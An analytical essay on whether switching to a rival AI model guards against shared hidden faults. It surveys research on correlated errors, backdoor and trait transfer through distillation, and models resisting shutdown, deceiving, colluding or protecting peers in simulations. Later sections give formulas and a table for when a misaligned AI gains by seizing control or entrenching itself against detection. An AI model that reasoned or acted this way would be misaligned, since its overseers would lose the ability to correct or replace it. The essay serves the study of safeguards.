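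Trying more replacements may not help. If faults are independent, the chance that three replacements all share the first model's fault is 0.1%. If the common cause affects either every provider or none, the chance is about 58%. In that case, a company that also found the fault in its first replacement would gain little from trying a third model, which would almost certainly have it too.

### Models make many of the same mistakes

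Nobody can directly measure how often hidden faults coincide, so researchers have mostly compared wrong answers on tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

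With other differences controlled for, models from the same developer agreed only about two percentage points more often on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because exam writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others. Even unrelated models or students would pick the same wrong answer more than a third of the time when both err.

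Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at a different problem with such comparisons, which is that two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. They built on an older measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

*similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)*

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The paper's measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

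They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This weakens the objection, because the only good substitutes for a frontier model are other highly capable models, whose mistakes are the most alike. The researchers could not establish the cause, and they tested only multiple-choice questions.

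Models also resemble one another when there is no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each. The average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. The researchers suspected that the cause was shared data or training on text written by other models, but developers keep those details secret.

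Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that the original study's similarity test was too easy to pass. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% still exceeded the study's main similarity threshold. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. But people might also compare time to a river, and nobody collected their answers to check.

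### How much a change of developer helps

An organisation that changes developers wants the new model to be right where the old one was wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether models make the same errors, using 15 open-weight models from five families that judged whether claims were true. In one test, the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors always coincide.

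The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, when the models came from different families instead of the same one. With another way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the overlap between their errors, so a less accurate partner from a different family could cancel out the benefit of less overlap.

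Their formula for shared errors also fits the worked example. If both models have the same chance *p* of a fault, and *ρ* is the correlation between their faults, then:

*chance that the replacement for a faulty model is faulty too = p + ρ × (1 − p)*

With *p* at 10%, the chance that the replacement has the same fault is 42% if the correlation is 0.36 and 33% if it is 0.26. The 60% in the example requires a correlation of about 0.56. If serious faults overlapped as much as these errors did, moving to another family would help, but a third of replacements would still have the same fault.

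Correlations between pairs can also understate how often every model fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of 330 difficult mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. But the excess suggests that every model in the industry fails on some problems, as with the all-or-nothing cause in the worked example.

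Code follows a similar pattern. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Programs by different models often failed on the same inputs. Taking the majority answer from several models' programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Mixing models still worked better than using several programs from one model.

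Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and a company can look for more of it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, warn that the number of providers or model families is a poor guide to whether models will fail together. They estimated how much structure two models' answers share by measuring how well a program could compress the answers together. Among 38 models, pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, though the link was modest. When groups of five models decided by majority vote, those selected for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

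The method needs only the models' answers to ordinary questions, so a customer could use it to choose a reserve model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, also treats vendors' names as weak evidence that models are independent, and recommends measuring their independence again whenever a model changes.

### Shared mistakes are weak evidence of shared aims

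A wrong answer in an exam usually reflects missing knowledge, a tempting alternative or a badly written question, whereas misalignment concerns what a model is trying to achieve. Two models could miss all the same physics questions yet treat their users very differently. They could also make different mistakes in physics yet both learn to cheat whenever a test rewards it. Correlated mistakes show that developers' methods can produce the same failure in many models. This makes correlated aims more plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are.

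*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compares ability and behaviour in 25 models from seven developers, which made more than 800,000 decisions across 38 standard games from economics. The models were similarly good at coordinating with a partner and thinking several steps ahead, but they differed enormously in how often they cooperated.

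One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets three points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five points and the cooperator gets none. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did. In the last of ten rounds, when the other player could no longer retaliate, Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, always defected in that round.

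A model's choices in a game reflect its aims more directly than its exam answers do, and these choices differed far more than its abilities did. Cooperating in a game still isn't the same as being aligned, since a company may want its agent to compete.

But the differences didn't last. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four generations. GPT-4o Mini therefore behaved more like the newest Gemini Flash than like OpenAI's later GPT-5 Nano. A customer who chose a rival for its different behaviour would have to check that behaviour again after every upgrade.

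### The case for real differences

Developers have different ideas about how a model should behave, and some publish them in documents called model specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes more than 300,000 scenarios that forced twelve frontier models to put one value ahead of another. Priorities differed systematically between model families, even though their developers had similar training objectives.

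By contrast, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that ten models made almost identical choices in 3,000 real-world dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 or more between every pair. The scenarios probably explain much of the difference. Models may agree on the dilemmas people commonly face but disagree when their developers' principles conflict. The same study found only a weak correlation, 0.32, between models' stated values and those their choices reflected, so a rival model's stated values are a poor guide to what it will do.

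Tests of harmful behaviour provide more direct evidence. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put ten models from five providers into 35 simulated workplaces, 25 times each. While doing routine tasks, the model came across a threat to its position, such as a planned shutdown or a loss of access, and an opportunity to respond harmfully, though nobody asked it to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never responded harmfully, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often. The highest and lowest rates differed by 62 percentage points.

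A company that left Gemini 3.1 Pro for Claude Sonnet 4.6 because of such behaviour would probably be safer. This is good evidence for the objection, though only for faults that show up in tests. The scenarios were meant to be realistic, but a model that recognised a test could still behave better than it would in real use.

Other results give less reason to trust that changing developers will avoid the fault. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 frontier models that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade dishonesty. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% were misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. All 20 simulations included such emails. Models that performed better were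 not reliably more honest. Running low on stock raised the odds of a misaligned email by more than half, which suggests that a replacement may also misbehave if it faces the same pressures.

### How a fault passes from one model to another

Two models can develop the same fault separately if their developers make the same mistake. Many developers train models with rewards, and a reward may fail to measure what they really want. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) argues that causes like this are not specific to one company's training, so serious misalignment in any frontier model is evidence about the others. So if the model a company removes turns out to be misaligned, the company has more reason than before to suspect the replacement.

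A fault can also pass directly from one model to another through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model to reproduce the output of a "teacher". They often do this to get a cheaper model with much of a larger one's ability. In one common form, the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible answer. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) explains that when the teacher gives some probability to a wrong answer, training pushes the student towards that answer too. In its experiments, imperfect teachers passed on their errors disproportionately.

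Misalignment can also spread from a teacher model to a student trained to imitate it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students learned from teachers with different kinds of misalignment. Changing the teacher substantially changed how the student misbehaved, but changing which model had written the training text made little difference. The students learned from the teacher's full set of output probabilities. Outsiders usually can't get these from a closed model, so this kind of spread is most relevant to models from the same developer.

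Developers might hope to stop a fault from spreading by removing suspicious text from the training data. An experiment that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 showed that this can fail. They called the effect subliminal learning, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers throw away any output that contains anything except numbers.
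4. They train a student on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "owl" much more often than before.

In the original experiments, the trait passed through the numbers only if teacher and student had the same base, meaning the model that developers start from before further training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The internal state behind the teacher's love of owls also slightly affects which numbers it produces. A student with the same base can match those numbers by moving towards the same state, and so pick up the love of owls. In a model with a different base, that state affects numbers differently, so learning to match the teacher's numbers mostly moves the model towards other states.

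Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) linked it to LoRA, a low-compute training method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the paper's experiments, training the whole model eliminated the effect, and changing the standing instructions before the question often did too.

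Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, dispute that LoRA itself is the cause. They think the effect grows whenever training is less free to change the student. They trained students on about 26,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. When training could change all of the student's parameters, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% when training used the smallest possible LoRA addition. But full training could also pass on the preference if it used far more data, and frontier developers have plenty of data. They also found weak transfer between models with different bases.

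More worrying traits can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a backdoor (hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) and of a tendency to hack in a simulated task. The results depended heavily on the exact set-up. In all these experiments, researchers planted the traits on purpose, so the results show that traits can spread this way but not how often real faults do.

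### Siblings and rivals

The shared-base condition matters when an organisation chooses a replacement, because a sibling from the same developer may well have the same base, and the developer may have trained it partly on the suspect model's output. Even careful filtering might not have kept a fault out. The developer could make a safer sibling by going back to a base from before the fault arose and avoiding any data that the suspect model wrote or scored, but that would be hard for a company whose models already do much of its research.

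A rival that trained its own base is much less exposed to subliminal learning, but it could still have learned from the suspect model's ordinary writing. In a related experiment that Feng and colleagues discuss, preferences passed between unrelated models through answers to everyday requests, probably because filtering had left faint traces of them. A different brand also doesn't guarantee a different base, since companies can build on the same open-weight model.

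The best replacement therefore depends on where the fault came from:

| Source of the fault | A sibling from the same developer | A rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in training one version | Probably free of the fault, unless it learned from that version's output | Probably free of it |
| The base model | Probably has the fault if it shares the base | Probably free of it, unless both companies built on the same base |
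| One developer's own methods | May have it | Probably free of it |
| Data or methods common to the industry | May have it | May have it |

OpenAI knew which update had made GPT-4o too flattering, so it could simply withdraw it. An organisation that suspects a model has a hidden aim probably won't know where the aim came from when it has to act. A rival's model is then the better choice, because in every row of the table it is at least as likely as a sibling to be free of the fault. Moving to a rival's model costs more, and it gives little protection against faults common to the industry. For those, the organisation needs a fallback that doesn't rely on a frontier model, such as older software or people who can still do the work.

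### When the replacement inspects the old model's work

A replacement usually inherits code, notes and unfinished tasks, and its users may ask it to look for damage that the old model left behind. That check is less reliable if the two models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In some of the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. A new model may therefore approve the old one's code only because both miss the same errors.

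The new model might also favour the old one. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured how much five models seemed to consider the welfare of other AI models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family than for others, though the researchers could not tell whether concern for welfare was the cause. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that, in some tests, models acted to protect other models from shutdown.

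A model from an unrelated family is a better reviewer than one from the same family, but its approval isn't enough for software that could do serious harm. People can check the most sensitive parts, and automated tests can show whether a program does what it should without relying on any model's review.

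## Does easy replacement discourage entrenchment or invite it?

An organisation that hands its software to a new model may find that only the old model could maintain it easily. The objection's last claim is that an AI can't cause such dependence to any serious degree. Easy replacement could help keep that claim true, since a model gains little leverage from work that a rival can soon take over. It could also undermine the claim, because a model that expects to be replaced has a reason to entrench itself before that happens. And if customers keep whichever models are hardest to leave, such models could become common without any of them trying to stay.

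### Rivals as a safeguard

The idea that competing AIs keep one another in check is older than today's chatbot market. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks, not a single agent with its own aims. Drexler argued that this arrangement allows competition and adversarial checks, in which one AI tests another's work, and that collusion between AIs is "fragile and easily disrupted".

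The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the way organisations behave. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he expects law and competition to push many suppliers to make their AIs behave well. He argues that suppliers already test their AIs closely because testing is cheap and they are liable for the damage their AIs cause. Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023) quotes him as saying that the best AIs in each area have many similarly able competitors. His main comparison, in Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again*, is with large organisations. These are already far more capable than any one person, and their leaders take more than their share, but competition between organisations keeps the problem tolerable.

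For a single model, the argument is that seeking leverage is futile. Suppose a model leaves gaps in a program's documentation so that nobody else can maintain it. If a rival model can read the code and fill the gaps in an afternoon, the first model has gained nothing and has given its users a reason to replace it. The rival's provider would point out the gaps to win the customer.

Competition only restrains behaviour that somebody notices. Hanson accepts that it sometimes leads firms to cheat customers in ways they can't see, though he thinks this is rare. Missing documentation is easy to overlook because busy human programmers leave plenty of gaps in theirs too. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also questions the comparison with organisations, arguing that AIs will become much more intelligent than any organisation that competition now restrains.

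The rivals might also cooperate. A commenter on Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay on how an AI catastrophe might unfold, points out that AIs may not have people's coordination costs, since they could merge their goals or become copies of one another. Present models give some reason for concern. Competition didn't keep frontier models honest in the simulated vending-machine market, and in other tests models acted to protect other models from shutdown.

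A rival model has little to gain by hiding another model's tricks unless the two share a goal. Competition is therefore a fairly good safeguard against crude attempts at entrenchment, particularly when the rival comes from an unrelated model family, but it protects poorly against attempts that look like ordinary sloppy work.

### Less to lose, but less time

A model that expects to stay in use for years risks a lot by misbehaving. One that expects replacement soon has less to lose. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI that cares only about its own task would do better by seizing control than by letting people keep the power to shut it down. The AI gets a reward *r* in every period it runs, and people shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It also discounts the future, valuing each period's reward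 at a fraction *γ* of the one before. Seizing control uses up one period, costs *C* and ends the risk of shutdown for good:

*gain from acting = γr / (1 − γ) − C − r / (1 − γ(1 − p))*

If *γ* is 0.99 and *p* is 1%, seizing control is worth 99*r* minus whatever the AI loses by doing it, and complying is worth about 50*r*. The AI is better off seizing control if that loss is less than about 49*r*. If *p* rises to 10%, complying is worth only about 9*r*, so the AI is better off seizing control at any loss up to about 90*r*. According to this formula, making a misaligned AI easier to replace gives it more reason to seize control.

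But the formula assumes that the attempt succeeds immediately and never fails. Becoming indispensable takes time, and people may notice. A simpler comparison allows for both:

*expected gain = chance of success × months gained − chance of detection × months lost*

Suppose a model that succeeds in making itself hard to replace would stay in use for 60 months in total, while one caught trying would be removed immediately. A model with more time left before its replacement has longer to try, but it also has more to lose if caught. The probabilities in the table are invented.

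| Months the model would otherwise stay in use | Chance of success | Expected gain if the chance of detection is 50% | Expected gain if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | −0.4 months | +0.8 months |
| 12 | 20% | +3.6 months | +8.4 months |
| 36 | 30% | −10.8 months | +3.6 months |

When the chance of detection is 50%, a model with one year left has a reason to try to entrench itself, but a model with three months or three years left does not. Three months leaves almost no time to succeed, and a model with three years left has too much to lose if it is caught. Shortening a model's expected service from three years to one could therefore invite entrenchment, while shortening it to three months could prevent it. When the chance of detection is only 10%, a model has a reason to try in all three cases.

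Ready rivals also make an attempt at entrenchment less likely to succeed, an effect Saklakov's formula leaves out. If rehearsed replacements cut the chance of success for the model with a year left from 20% to 5%, its expected gain at a 50% chance of detection falls from 3.6 months to −3.6 months. So rivals discourage entrenchment if they are good enough to defeat it, but they may encourage it if they only threaten the model's place. This may happen when an organisation talks about switching but never practises it.

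Saklakov shows that if an AI loses nothing by acting, a rational overseer who knows this will shut it down before it acts. The overseer gives up little by doing so when a good substitute is available.

The comparison applies only to a model that values its own continued use. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that training could produce such models, which it calls influence-seekers. It suggests offering them "retirement packages", such as freedom to do what they like with their own parameters in an isolated data centre. A model that expected this would gain less by entrenching itself. But the essay points out that the developer would still need a useful AI, and the next one might not accept the offer.

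### How hard-to-leave models could spread

Entrenchment could also spread without any model calculating how it would benefit. Suppose two kinds of AI product are equally good, but 40% of customers leave one kind each year and only 10% leave the other, because leaving it is harder. Each kind starts with half the market, and customers who leave choose between the two at random. After five years, the hard-to-leave kind has 73% of the market, and its share eventually settles at 80%. The market would stay evenly divided only if four in five departing customers chose the easy-to-leave kind.

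Customers in this example get stuck more often with the product that traps them, though they never prefer it. The same process could shape the models if developers copied the products that kept their customers, or trained models on how long people kept using them. Such training might reward writing thin documentation, even though nobody had asked for it. No one seems to have tested whether this happens. Drexler warned of a related effect, in which competition favours AIs that produce "perversely appealing messages".

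Christiano describes a similar kind of selection during training. Developers search for models that do well on some measure. A model that sought influence would do well on it, because good performance is a way to gain influence. If developers gave more responsibility to models that seemed nice and straightforward, seeming that way would become the best strategy for a model seeking influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such models, but he thinks they could be very hard to remove once they had survived it.

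According to the essay, patterns of this kind tend to take over large systems "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". This partly supports the objection, since rival models provide competition. Competition should weaken influence-seekers if customers reward models for work that is easy to check and hand over, but it could strengthen them if customers mostly reward models for being hard to give up.

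Replacing every suspicious model also has a drawback, because the ones left may be those that best hide their aims. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control over its own training inside an isolated system. An AI that wants high scores may take the offer and reveal itself, but one that seeks influence would behave well because it would expect to be replaced otherwise. Customers who switch models at the first sign of trouble select for concealment in the same way.

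A model that misbehaves openly should still be replaced, because it can do real damage. But when every model can predict that misbehaviour will get it replaced, a clean record is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

### Bias in AI-written code

A model's ordinary programming work can make it harder to replace. Another model will struggle to take over a program if only its author understands its structure, if it depends on one provider's services, or if nobody recorded why it works as it does. Researchers have mostly studied the dependence on services, which is easy to see in the code.

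*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) begins with an incident in which one of the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to fix a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service.

The team then gave 17,014 programming requests to seven models, all now old. When a request left the choice of service open, the models relied heavily on a few providers. Their median score was 0.80 on the Gini index, where 0 means that a model uses every provider equally and a value near 1 means that one provider gets almost everything. When a request contained code that already used a particular service, the models replaced that service in 2% of their answers. In a separate test, 87% of participants didn't notice such replacements and accepted the code.

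The models often favoured companies other than their own developers. DeepSeek-V2.5, for instance, used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs. Popularity explains only part of the pattern, since Microsoft Azure had 23% of the cloud market but the models used it in only 2% of their cloud-hosting programs.

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their own providers' services. It compared ten models from companies with ties to a large provider of software services with three models from companies that had no known ties to the providers in the test. Any model might choose Google's services simply because they are well known, so the three independent models served as a baseline. On single requests, six of the ten chose their own provider's services significantly more often than the independent models did. The largest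 difference was for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often.

The bias grew when the models worked as agents building ten-file programs. It rose to 39.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 12.2 to 30.8 points for Amazon's Nova Pro. Early choices also carried over into later work. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for about 90% of the services in later files that did unrelated jobs, such as translating text. Some of this is sensible, since one account is simpler to manage than several. But of the five models the researchers could compare this way, four stayed with their own provider significantly more than the independent models stayed with that provider.

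None of this is evidence of a plan, because Catal and colleagues measured what the models chose and not why. They also warn against treating the results as a sign of intent. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* attributes agents' choices to their training data, the limits of the project, vendors' influence and users' settings. Gemini, for example, could favour Google's services just because its training included many good examples of them.

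The bias also ties customers to a cloud provider more than to a model. Any capable model can maintain a program that stores its files with Google. A program is tied more closely to a model family when it calls the provider's language model or embedding model, and Catal and colleagues' test included both. They did not measure how much it would cost to move the programs to another provider.

Models are also writing more components from scratch. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports on tests in which Claude Code added features to four small projects. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own component instead of choosing an existing product or library in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Amplifying sells such tests to software vendors, so it benefits if they worry about the results.

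Writing a component from scratch avoids dependence on a vendor, but a custom component comes only with what the model wrote down, whereas a popular product has public documentation and thousands of programmers who know it. In these tests, the model's notes were often useful. For about a third of its custom components, Fable 5 named a product that could replace them. For all 16 of its caches, which keep data ready for quick reuse, it named Redis. In one case, it wrote that it had kept the component's connection to the rest of the program small so that someone could replace the component later. A model trying to become indispensable would have had good reason to omit such notes.

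### When the freedom to leave rewards safer models

Customers could counter selection for hard-to-leave models by paying more for safe ones and leaving the rest. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how far a market would reward safety when one AI provider serves several competing firms. Unsafe answers cost the firms money through fines and damaged reputations. The provider can pay for safety training that helps every firm, and each firm can pay for additional training that helps only itself. Each firm negotiates its own fee with the provider.

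Competition among the firms generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose extra training would cost the provider $600,000 and save ten firms $100,000 each. If the provider can charge the firms 40% of what they save, it would receive $400,000 and lose $200,000 by doing the training, even though the firms would save $1 million in total.

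In Tsoy's analysis, firms that can move to a rival provider can bargain for lower fees, but spending on safety stays the same because the provider still collects the same share of any further improvement in safety. Firms that use an open-weight model instead generally end up with less safety training in total, because they no longer benefit from a provider's spending.

Tsoy's results depend on the firms paying for accidents. If they didn't pay, they would have no financial reason to prefer a safer model, however easily they could switch. In the analysis, higher fines lead to more spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and may slow AI adoption.

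The analysis covers frequent, minor failures such as toxic answers or bad legal advice and excludes catastrophic risks. Buyers can count minor failures and use them to compare models, but they can't do the same with a hidden aim that has not yet caused harm. Much of the eventual harm might also fall on people who never bought the model. The freedom to switch models is therefore likely to make them more reliable in ways customers notice, but it gives developers much less reason to look for concealed misalignment.

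### Checks that keep work transferable

The most direct way for an organisation to check whether a model is becoming harder to replace is to regularly give some of the model's work to a rival. This doesn't require knowing the model's motives. Each month, staff could have both models make the same few routine changes to the organisation's software, starting from the same code, notes and tests. If the rival falls further behind over several months, replacement is probably getting harder.

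The rival may be a weaker model, so staff should also try both on code that neither wrote. Suppose the rival takes 20% longer than the usual model on that code, but 80% longer on code the usual model wrote. The rival's general weakness explains only the 20% gap. Something about the usual model's code or notes makes them harder for others to use, and an engineer can look for the cause, which may be innocent.

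Staff should choose the tasks at random and not announce them beforehand. Otherwise, a model could write good documentation for the parts of the program that the tasks cover and neglect the rest. Developers should also avoid training the model on the results. Redwood Research warns that training against a test for misalignment can produce models that pass the test and are still misaligned.

Several other checks need only a few hours:

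- **Readable records.** An assessor picks a recent decision by an agent and asks an employee to explain, using only the written records, what the agent did, why, and how to undo it. If the employee has to ask the agent, the records aren't good enough.
- **Outside services.** The assessor compares the current list of services and software packages with the list from three months earlier, and asks who approved each addition.
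- **Named replacements.** For each important component, the assessor looks for a note saying what could replace it. If nobody has tried the replacement, an engineer can install it in a test copy of the program and time the work.

The list of services needs checking because an agent may not report what it added. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for an experiment, notes that coding agents add outside software without explicit instruction, and that people may not find out until a security audit or a licence check. The experiment will test whether written instructions reliably change agents' choices, and how accurately agents disclose those choices.

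Earlier results suggest that instructions help but aren't enough. When Zhang and colleagues told models to keep the service already in the code, the share of answers that replaced it fell from about 30% to 10%, on a set of requests that included many known to cause replacements. In Catal and colleagues' tests, just showing models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias towards their own providers.

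Organisations seem more able to leave a provider later if people make the first choice. When Catal and colleagues gave three models a first file that used one provider, the later files largely followed it, though more so when it was the model's own provider. An organisation that wants to be able to leave can therefore have its engineers choose the main services before an agent starts work, and require a person's approval for any change to them.
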